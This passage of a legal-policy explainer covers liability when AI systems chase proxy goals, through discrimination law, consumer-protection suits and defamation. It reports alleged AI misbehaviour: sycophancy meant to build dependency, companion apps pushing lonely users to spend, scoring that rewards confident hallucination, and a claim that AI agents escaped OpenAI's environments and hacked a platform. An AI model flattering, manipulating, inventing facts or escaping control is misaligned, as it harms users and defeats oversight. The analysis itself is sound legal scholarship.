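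In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, excluding it moved some of its share to the victim, the user or both, rather than all of it to the company. Part of this is arithmetic, since the remaining shares must together rise to 100 percent. After allowing for that, blame still shifted to the victim or the user in 27 percent of judgements. One participant originally gave the victim 10 percent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. With the AI excluded, the victim's share rose to 25 percent and the company's fell to 30.

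In a final round, participants learned how their percentages would affect the payment. Few changed their answers enough to matter. Those who learned about a rule with a threshold moved only 10 of 258 judgements across it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One person reduced a victim's fault from 50 percent to 49, just enough to preserve the award, and gave essentially the same reasons as before.

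Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. A victim could then collect the whole award from any one of the careless parties, not just that party's share. This would help if a small app company went bankrupt and the developer of the underlying model was also at fault, but it would not help a victim who had taken the blame herself.

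The participants read short descriptions alone, without witnesses or deliberation, and none of the four cases concerned mental illness from a companion app. The result is still worrying for Nora because she is both the user and the victim, so any blame that jurors shifted from the AI to either role would reduce her award.

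## Does anti-discrimination law reach a system that chose the wrong target?

American hospitals use software to decide which patients get extra care, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. One such tool is the one in Lu's example, which passed over Black patients in poor health and is the best-documented case of a proxy goal that harmed one racial group. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital.

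The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained the tool to predict each patient's costs for the coming year. It predicted cost about equally well for both races. At the median score, Black patients cost 5,147 dollars and White patients 4,995. But Black patients cost 1,801 dollars a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had more trouble getting care and less trust in doctors. The tool therefore scored them lower than equally sick White patients, although race was not among its inputs. At the threshold for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above that threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally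 sick. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. They took the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest and measured how many were Black and what share of all patients' costs and illnesses that 3 percent accounted for.

| Target | Black patients in the group | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic illnesses |
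|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and the new target reduced that difference by 84 percent. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the tool, and demanded that it show the tool did not discriminate or stop using it. In 2024 the federal health department adopted a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive its money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools.

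No court seems to have awarded the patients anything, and they would have had trouble suing. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs can sue under it only for intentional discrimination. Courts disagree about whether the Affordable Care Act of 2010 gives patients a broader right.

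### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. A lender that rejected applicants from certain postcodes to exclude Black borrowers would be guilty of it even if it never recorded anyone's race. The developer of the hospital tool probably was not, since it had left race out and chosen a target that most of its industry used. Amina, whom the companion app showed loans at 29 percent, would also struggle to prove disparate treatment, because nobody at the company told the model to charge people of her ethnic background more.

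Disparate impact doesn't depend on intent. It covers a neutral rule or model that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a power company required a high-school diploma for jobs that people without one were already doing well. The Court held that Title VII, the part of the 1964 act on employment, also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claim proceeds in three steps:

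1. The plaintiff identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's need and that the employer refuses to adopt.

A worker who wins under Title VII can get the job or back pay, but Congress allows punitive damages and damages for distress only when the discrimination was intentional.

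Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for the disparity in their Uniform Guidelines of 1978. They generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a tool screens 500 men and 500 women and passes 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The selection rates are 60 and 42 percent, a ratio of 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold. The tool would have to pass 240 women to reach it. Courts also look at statistical significance, because chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7 percent of the time if each group had only 50 people, though it is not a plausible explanation with 500 in each group.

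The four-fifths rule would have missed the problem with the hospital tool. By a rough calculation from Obermeyer and colleagues' figures, the tool automatically selected about 4.5 percent of Black patients and 2.8 percent of White patients. Black patients were selected at a higher rate, but given how sick they were, the rate should have been higher still. Detecting the bias required comparing equally sick patients, using a measure of illness other than the tool's target. Likewise, job applicants need a separate measure of ability to prove that a hiring tool's target is a poor one.

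### When a different target is the alternative

Whether another target counts as a less discriminatory alternative depends on how the court describes the defendant's need. If the hospital needs to forecast spending, total cost is the best target by definition. If it needs to find patients who would benefit from extra care, predicting chronic illness serves that need better and nearly doubles the share of Black patients selected. Even if the hospital argued that the programme also aims to save money, savings alone would have been a good reason to switch from total cost. The programme saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the model trained on avoidable costs found more of those costs than the model trained on total cost, while selecting 50% more Black patients.

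Most defendants will have a better answer than that, because a new target often makes a model somewhat worse at something the company legitimately needs, and many courts expect an alternative to work about as well as the original. The plaintiff also has to show that the defendant refused the alternative, which would have been hard here because the manufacturer started work on a new target soon after the researchers contacted it. An outsider who wants to test other targets also needs the training data, which plaintiffs usually get only after surviving a motion to dismiss.

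Amina would have an easier case if the law still allowed her to bring it. The app chose her loan offers by how long they would keep her on the app, which has nothing to do with whether she would repay. Longer sessions earn the company money, but if that counted as a business need, any profitable discrimination would be lawful. She could also easily name an alternative, which is to show each user the cheapest loan she qualifies for.

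### A tenant-screening settlement

*Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, a class action in Massachusetts, concerned a score that landlords used to predict whether applicants would be good tenants. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a long record of paying her rent, applied for a flat with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covers much of the holder's rent. The landlord rejected her because of her score. She alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history and debts unrelated to rent but ignored the voucher, and so disadvantaged Black and Hispanic voucher holders.

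SafeRent settled without admitting wrongdoing, and a federal judge approved the settlement in November 2024. The company paid about 2.3 million dollars, including the lawyers' fees. It also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless an outside organisation had validated the score. The validation term matters more for a proxy goal than the payment does, because the company must show that its score works for the people it had misjudged before scoring them again. The term requires nothing for applicants without vouchers.

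### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his 40s, sued Workday in February 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to sort job applications. He alleges that the software's recommendations disadvantage applicants because of race, age and disability, and that one employer rejected him in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so Mobley needed a theory that made a software vendor liable. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be the employers' agent, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), because it was plausible that they had delegated to it their traditional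 job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. If this theory survives, it will matter far beyond Workday, because a vendor chooses what its model predicts for thousands of employers at once, while an employer who loses a suit can usually only switch the feature off.

In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide group for the age claims, which let other applicants join. HR Dive reports that in January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, claim disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts agree with Workday, but a 2017 ruling in Lin's district held that applicants can bring such claims. The age claims were still pending in November. In June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California law. According to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026), Workday had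 objected that the state's law does not cover its screening of people outside California for jobs outside California, but Lin reasoned that the discrimination could have happened at its California headquarters.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the latest filings, dated 10 November 2026. Workday asked Lin not to let applicants sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability, and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It says there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored most of them. It also says the case involves three separate features, built by two companies on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

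Workday disputes causation by pointing out that the plaintiffs describe the same result, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications for most jobs fail, so accounts from rejected people are weak evidence either way. A better test would compare the success of older and younger applicants at the same employer before and after it turned a feature on. Workday says that the discovery data contains no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation, so the plaintiffs do not seem to have such a test yet.

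If they prove a disparity, the case will depend on the target. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's CV with the job posting. Resemblance to the posting is a proxy for being good at the job, and whoever defends the feature would need evidence that this resemblance predicts job performance.

### Feeds, chatbots and groups without a name

Federal anti-discrimination statutes cover particular fields, chiefly employment, housing, credit, education and federally funded programmes. They apply to a feed when it delivers something in one of those fields, as the US government's settlement with Meta over housing advertisements illustrates. They generally do not apply to a feed that makes one ethnic group angrier than another, or to a chatbot that gives women worse career advice. A federal statute on public accommodations lists hotels, restaurants and theatres, and many courts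 have refused to extend it to websites.

Anti-discrimination law is also limited to protected traits, while a model can sort people by anything that predicts its target, such as an old phone, slow scrolling or a habit of replying after midnight. Nora's companion app may have learned that lonely people who sleep badly respond best to warm messages. If it exploits them, it singles out a real and vulnerable group, but neither loneliness nor insomnia is a protected trait. Nora might argue that depression is a disability, though she became depressed only after the alleged exploitation began. Adding new traits to the statutes would not help much, because the model can quickly form another group.

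### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to stop using disparate impact. Its effect varies by field because an agency can repeal its own rules but not an act of Congress.

The largest change is in credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by lenders, and its regulations had recognised an "effects test" since the 1970s. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the test barred neutral practices that disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless they met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less discriminatory way. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule abolishing the test, effective after 90 days. Lenders still may not use a neutral criterion as a proxy for a protected trait, but that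 is disparate treatment, which Amina would find hard to prove. Two advocacy groups and two companies sued in May to overturn the rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program reports that the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules for federally funded programmes without asking for public comment. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026. Private plaintiffs lost little, since *Sandoval* had already prevented them from suing under those rules, but the government might have used the rules to sue on behalf of patients like those in the hospital study. The housing department has proposed to rescind its disparate-impact rules too, but tenants like Louis can still bring disparate-impact claims because the Supreme Court upheld them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

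The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, points out that Title VII would remain in force for private plaintiffs and state agencies, and that employers would lose a safe harbour, because the guidelines also set out how to validate a test. But the EEOC supported Mobley early in his case, and a plaintiff who sued today could not expect that help. That help matters most in claims about algorithms, because a regulator can demand records that an applicant doesn't know exist.

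Whether Amina can still sue depends on how judges read the credit statute. The CFPB argues that the statute's text never mentions effects and that the old test relied on legislative history. The groups challenging the rule reply that the statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, which they consider the same effects-based language that the Supreme Court relied on in *Griggs*. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute covers effects. Since its 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Workday has invoked that decision against older readings of the age statute, and Amina could invoke it against the CFPB.

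### Is disparate-impact liability a good idea?

Opponents of disparate-impact liability say that an employer that fears a lawsuit may quietly hire by race to remove a disparity, which civil rights law forbids and which is unfair to the people it rejects. They add that the disparity often began long before the employer was involved, in schools or hospitals it does not run. They also argue that a large company that tests a model on enough groups will find a disparity somewhere, and that proving business necessity is expensive even when the model is sound.

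Supporters answer that intent is easy to hide and hard to prove. This argument is stronger for AI than it was for diploma requirements, because an optimiser can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. A law limited to disparate treatment would not have reached the hospital tool, even though it withheld care from people who were sicker than those it selected. Disparate-impact law can also expose mistakes that ordinary accuracy checks miss. Cost looked like a good proxy for health by the usual measures of prediction quality, and researchers found the problem only when they compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score.

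The objection about quotas is serious when a developer adjusts scores until two groups pass at the same rate, but much weaker when the developer changes the target. None of the three models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained used race as an input, and the model trained on illness selected more Black patients because more of them were ill. A developer that picks a target partly because of its racial results might still face a disparate-treatment claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing that White candidates did best. Choosing a better target before scoring anyone is safer, because no applicant has yet earned a result that the company could take away.

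### Colorado's attempt

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on algorithmic discrimination. Its AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination, including disparate impact, in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. The Act never took effect. The legislature postponed it, the AI company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports.

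The replacement, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's suit. The state's attorney general has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that this promise is too vague for companies to plan around. The promise also suits proxy goals poorly, because a developer that innocently chooses the wrong target, as the hospital tool's maker seems to have done, would be a low priority.

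The draft rules also require meaningful human review, which Crenshaw cites as an example of the obligations with the highest impact. The hospital study gives some idea of what review can achieve. The hospital referred patients who scored above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them using further information from their records. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Enrolling people at random among those with similar scores would have produced a figure of 18.3 percent, and choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have produced 26.9 percent. The doctors could correct individual scores, but they still worked from a ranking by cost.

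## When does consumer law treat an optimised system as unfair or deceptive?

Unlike anti-discrimination law, consumer law protects anyone who buys or uses a product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in trade. The FTC enforces that ban, and private people cannot sue under it. Every state has a similar statute, known as a UDAP law, under which the state's attorney general and often consumers can sue. An enforcer does not have to show that an app is a product or that its maker owed a duty of care. The economic loss rule also matters less, because these statutes exist largely to protect people's money.

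### Why enforcers look for a false claim

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, which many state courts follow, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

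Enforcers prefer deception claims mainly because they have less to prove. Suppose the company behind Nora's companion app advertises better sleep, although its own test found that the app's bedtime messages reduced users' sleep by 40 minutes a night. An enforcer could win with the advert, the test result and some evidence that customers care about sleep. It would not have to prove that session length was the wrong goal, that the app made Nora depressed or that a safer design existed.

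But a company that promises nothing specific is hard to hold liable for deception. Courts treat a slogan like "your new best friend" as puffery, a boast too vague to be false. Silence usually isn't deceptive either, though a half-truth can be. In *International Harvester* (1984), a manufacturer had known for years that its tractors could spray hot fuel on their drivers. The FTC decided that the company's silence was not deceptive, but that its failure to warn farmers properly was unfair.

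### Could a compulsive user have avoided the harm?

Under the federal statute, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a substantial injury is usually a loss of money or a risk to health or safety. A small loss to each of many people can be enough, which suits claims against an app with millions of users. But emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". A footnote leaves room for extreme cases and cites the federal ban on harassing late-night phone calls by debt collectors. An enforcer could compare Nora's bedtime messages to those calls, but her diagnosed depression is a better basis for a claim because it is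 an injury to her health.

The FTC has tried to extend unfairness to psychological harm. In 2022 it alleged that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had acted unfairly by switching on voice and text chat by default, which let strangers bully and threaten children and teenagers. Epic settled, so no judge decided whether that harm was substantial.

Consumers can reasonably avoid an injury if they have reason to expect it and the means to prevent it. By the fourth month Nora knew that she was losing sleep, so the company could argue, as it would to a jury considering her own fault, that she was free to delete the app. One reply is that the company had tuned the app to keep her using it. The 1980 statement gives this reply some support, because it allows the FTC to act when a seller creates or exploits an "obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". One of the statement's examples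 is selling fraudulent cures to people seriously ill with cancer.

The company's own experiments could help decide the point. If users who received the bedtime messages said goodnight at the same time as other users but stayed 50 minutes longer, they were probably trying to leave and failing. If they said goodnight later and were still glad the next day that they had stayed up, they may just have enjoyed the conversation.

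The third condition resembles the risk-utility test for design defects, except that only benefits to consumers or competition count, which helps enforcers. Extra revenue from compulsive use does not count, although the FTC also considers how much a remedy would cost the company.

### *New Mexico v. Meta*

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 under the state's UDAP law, the Unfair Practices Act. He also alleged a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right held by the general public, such as the right to clean air. The New Mexico Department of Justice says the case targets Meta's own design choices and deceptive statements, not users' posts. This framing was meant to keep the case outside Section 230.

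After a seven-week trial, a Santa Fe jury found Meta liable on 24 March 2026. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reports that the jury upheld claims that Meta had misrepresented how safe its platforms were and had engaged in unconscionable practices. In New Mexico, unconscionable practices can mean taking grossly unfair advantage of a person's lack of knowledge, experience or capacity. The second claim comes closer to challenging a proxy goal, because it concerns how Meta treated teenagers as well as what it told them.

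The act allows a penalty of up to 5,000 dollars per violation, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law*. The jury counted 37,500 young users for each of the two claims, or 75,000 violations, and imposed the maximum for every one:

37,500 × 2 × 5,000 = 375 million dollars.

The state had asked for more than 2 billion dollars, using the same method for all 207,800 of the platforms' monthly teenage users in New Mexico. The jury did not explain its lower figure, but its instructions, quoted in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), suggest a reason. Jurors had to decide how many people under 18 used a platform because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. They apparently concluded that this was true of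 about 18 percent of the teenage users. They did not have to decide whether Instagram had made any of them ill.

That question came up in May, when Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim without a jury. In his judgment of 6 August, he found that Meta ranked posts to maximise engagement and time spent, and that its engagement features harmed teenagers. A 2020 Meta presentation showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent. Another, from 2022, reported that 18.3 percent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use. He wrote that, for many people, the design made it "irresistibly compelling to start scrolling and very difficult to stop". Although he was not applying the federal unfairness test, a finding like that would be strong evidence under it that a teenager could not reasonably avoid the harm.

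Biedscheid's finding on causation is more open to challenge. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated from a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils that 21 percent of those aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Ward adjusted for other causes that the survey recorded, but the survey cannot rule out that unhappiness leads teenagers to use social media more. The estimate also covers all platforms, not just Meta's. Meta's experts testified that the research does not establish causation, and Biedscheid rejected their approach as too restrictive. Even if Ward is right, 21 percent is far below the probability of causation that a single teenager would have to prove, but the state could win without identifying which teenagers Meta had harmed.

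Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay 567 million dollars into a fund to abate the nuisance, meaning to end it and repair its effects. Of this, 420 million is for treatment, 90 million for screening, and the rest for prevention, referrals and administration. He cut the state's proposed programme from 15 years to five, reduced the sum because other platforms shared the blame, and excluded funding for new clinics. The jury's penalties brought the total Meta owed to 942 million dollars.

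He also ordered changes for New Mexico users, most of which last five years:

- **AI chatbots.** Meta must prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. It must also stop adults from using them to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.
- **Notifications.** Meta may not send most push notifications to minors between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. or during school hours.
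- **Like counts.** These are hidden from minors unless a parent agrees to show them.
- **Time.** Minors may use Facebook and Instagram for no more than 90 hours a month in total, or about three hours a day.
- **Information.** Minors must see a banner linking to safety information at least once a week, and new users under 18 must see a screen about safe use every day for their first 30 days.

Biedscheid was unimpressed by Meta's surprise that people had not used its chatbots as intended. Meta had told him at length how teenagers get round its age checks, so he thought it should have expected them to misuse chatbots too. But his order prohibits only flirting with minors, so Meta could still tune a chatbot to keep users coming back.

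He treated feeds in the same way. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, had testified that Meta could rank posts by their long-run value to users, or ask people more often what they truly value. Biedscheid cited this evidence but ordered no change to the algorithms. He considered the state's requests "vague and aspirational", and thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. He left infinite scroll and autoplay alone partly because Meta's rivals also use them and were not in court. A future plaintiff could address the vagueness by proposing a measurable requirement, such as a limit on how heavily a feed may weight the time it predicts users will spend, but the constitutional objection would remain. Torrez welcomed the judgment but complained that decades-old laws limit what his office can do to protect children online, according to KANW (2026).

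Meta said it would appeal. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the safeguards cover only children in New Mexico and that Meta has no deadline for introducing them. The five-year period also stops running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

In October another Santa Fe judge, Francis Mathew, imposed a far larger penalty under the same act. A jury had found that Facebook misled users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that the jury counted about 43.9 million violations, which at 5,000 dollars each came to nearly 219.5 billion dollars. Mathew reduced the total to 25 billion, about 570 dollars per violation. Meta had argued that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw, relied on or was harmed by the statements, and that a huge fine would breach the state and federal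 constitutions. It plans to appeal, and its chief legal officer told ABC News that the suit amounts to "a tax on speech" (*Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026).

The privacy penalty is more than 60 times the penalty for misleading teenagers, although the judge in the teenagers' case also found widespread illness. The difference comes mostly from how each jury counted violations. The two results would give a company good reason to check its public statements, but less reason to change what its feed maximises.

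### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix report that the main allegation is that OpenAI deceptively promoted its products as safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful. The states also dispute the claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable". No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

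The attorneys general allege that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety through, for example, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research and an app-store rating for ages 12 and up. Most of their examples involve physical danger, such as encouraging suicide or giving bad medical advice, but they also mention poor tax advice, encouragement of delusions and damage to critical thinking. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

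In these suits, the states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency. This allegation is about a proxy goal, but the states could win on their main charge without proving it. They would only need to show that OpenAI made material claims about safety that were likely to mislead people.

In its published account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted releasing a sycophantic model. That admission could help the states, but the account also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI hid the problem afterwards. OpenAI's posts left out that test users returned more often. If the states can prove that this finding influenced the release, they could argue that OpenAI told users a half-truth about why the model flattered them. They would still have to show that the omission mattered to people deciding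 whether to use ChatGPT.

### A California suit against five developers

In November 2026, the non-profits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on a California statute against "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices.

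They chiefly allege that the companies sell AI systems knowing that the systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions" and cannot be reliably controlled. They allege that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's protected environments and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. They also cite the developers' own warnings of catastrophe, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, who estimated a 25 percent chance that AI will go "really, really badly".

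This challenge is broader than the state suits, because the plaintiffs object to the release of systems whose goals may be wrong, whether or not anyone lied about them. But the opening allegations concern cyberattacks and mass death, which are very different from Nora's depression or Victor's spending, so a judge who accepted the argument might not extend it to a flattering chatbot.

The plaintiffs face several obstacles. A private plaintiff under this statute must have lost money or property. California's highest court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, but money spent on the lawsuit doesn't count. California judges can also decline to issue an order that would draw them into complex economic policy. Any order would have to be specific enough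 for engineers to follow, and Biedscheid found no such order for Meta's algorithms. But suing five leading developers together reduces his other worry, that an order against one company would mainly help its rivals.

### Buttons and subscriptions

Consumer law applies more clearly when a design costs people money. Regulators call an interface a "dark pattern" when it steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. The FTC sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime, its paid subscription, without proper consent and had made it hard to leave. The cancellation process, known inside Amazon as Iliad after Homer's long poem, took six clicks over four pages with 15 options, by the FTC's count. The FTC also alleged that managers slowed or rejected simpler designs because those designs would reduce revenue.

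In September 2025, a few days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Of that, $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million people, or about $43 each. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime.

Sign-ups are a proxy for the number of people who want a service, but a confusing button raises sign-ups without making more people want the service. An automated system that tests thousands of layouts and keeps the one with the most sign-ups could arrive at such a button without any designer intending it. That would not be a defence, because neither the deception test nor the unfairness test requires intent.

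### Personalised prices

A seller can also train a model to predict the most that each customer will pay. The best argument for allowing personal prices based on these predictions is that they can let more people buy without raising anyone's price. Suppose 100 users of the companion app would pay up to 10 dollars for a virtual gift, and another 100 would pay up to 4. If everyone has to pay the same price, the company earns most by charging 10 dollars, and the second group won't buy the gift. With personal prices, it can charge the first group 10 dollars and the second group 4, so 100 more people can buy the gift and nobody pays more.

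The argument is weaker if the app has influenced what people will pay. If Victor would normally pay $4 but pays $10 after his companion tells him that it is lonely, the higher price does not show that he values the gift more. He also can't shop around, since only this company sells time with this companion. An enforcer could therefore argue that he suffered an injury he could not reasonably avoid. Deception would be harder to prove unless the company implied that everyone paid the same price.

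A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires many sellers to tell customers, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Victor would learn from the notice that the company had used his data, but not that other people paid less or that his loneliness had raised the price.

### Who gets the money back?

For decades the FTC obtained refunds by asking federal courts for them directly. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about deceptive payday loans, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the FTC had relied on allows injunctions but not refunds. The FTC can still seek refunds when a company breaks certain rules or statutes. It could seek them from Amazon because a 2010 statute on online subscriptions requires clear terms, consent and a simple way to cancel.

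Victor bought single gifts, not a subscription, so that statute would not help him. Unless the company settled, the FTC would first have to win an administrative case against it, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That standard is hard to meet for a new practice, such as letting a model learn which pleas make people spend.

State UDAP laws often let consumers sue for themselves, but many require them to have lost money or property. Nora might recover her subscription fees, but not compensation for eight months of depression. The amounts are also small. Under New Mexico's act, a consumer who has such a loss can claim the greater of that loss and 100 dollars, or up to three times as much if the company acted wilfully. The state can claim and keep a penalty of 5,000 dollars for each wilful violation.

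Victor did lose money, so he could sue under many of these laws. He would have to show that something unfair or deceptive led him to buy the gifts even though he knew their price, and the app's terms would probably send him to arbitration. An attorney general in many states can ask a court to order refunds for residents regardless of those terms, which gives Victor a better chance of recovering some of his 4,000 dollars.

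## What can people do when a system defames, exposes or manipulates them?

A refund would not help Paul, because he never paid for the companion app. The app's false claim that he lost his last job for stealing may not have cost him any money yet either. But the law may recognise a dignitary harm like his without proof of illness or lost money. Dignitary harms also include wrongs to a person's autonomy.

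### Why a chatbot invents a crime

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for answering "I don't know". They argue that this scoring rewards confident guessing and helps explain why models keep producing hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods.

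Suppose a colleague asks the app why Paul left his last job, and the model's best guess has a 10 percent chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, and admitting ignorance earns zero. If each wrong answer costs L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns

p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure. Its guess about Paul would earn −2.6.

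Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models on 4,326 factual questions. They then added a simple check, in which the model answered each question twice and gave no answer if its two answers disagreed. By their scores, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 percent to 14, but its correct answers also fell, from 49 percent to 42. Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, fell for all four models, so a company that chose between versions by accuracy alone would reject the safer one. Accuracy is a proxy goal here, because users want a model they can rely on.

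Scoring explains why false answers persist better than it explains where they come from. Kalai and colleagues show that after its first training on text, a model will get many one-off facts wrong even if the text contains no errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. In Paul's case, the app's goal of longer sessions also favoured invention, because gossip lengthens sessions and "I don't know" ends them. He would do better to challenge that goal than the use of accuracy benchmarks. Almost every developer uses those benchmarks, so a company accused of negligence can defend them as common practice, but this company chose to tune its app for session length.

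### What Paul would have to prove

To win a defamation claim, Paul must show that the app gave someone else a false and damaging statement about him, and that the company was at fault. Many states presume that an accusation of serious crime injures a person's reputation. Others, including Tennessee, require proof of actual injury, but humiliation or distress can be enough. Paul therefore doesn't have to prove physical danger or a special relationship, which courts often require when someone sues over distress alone.

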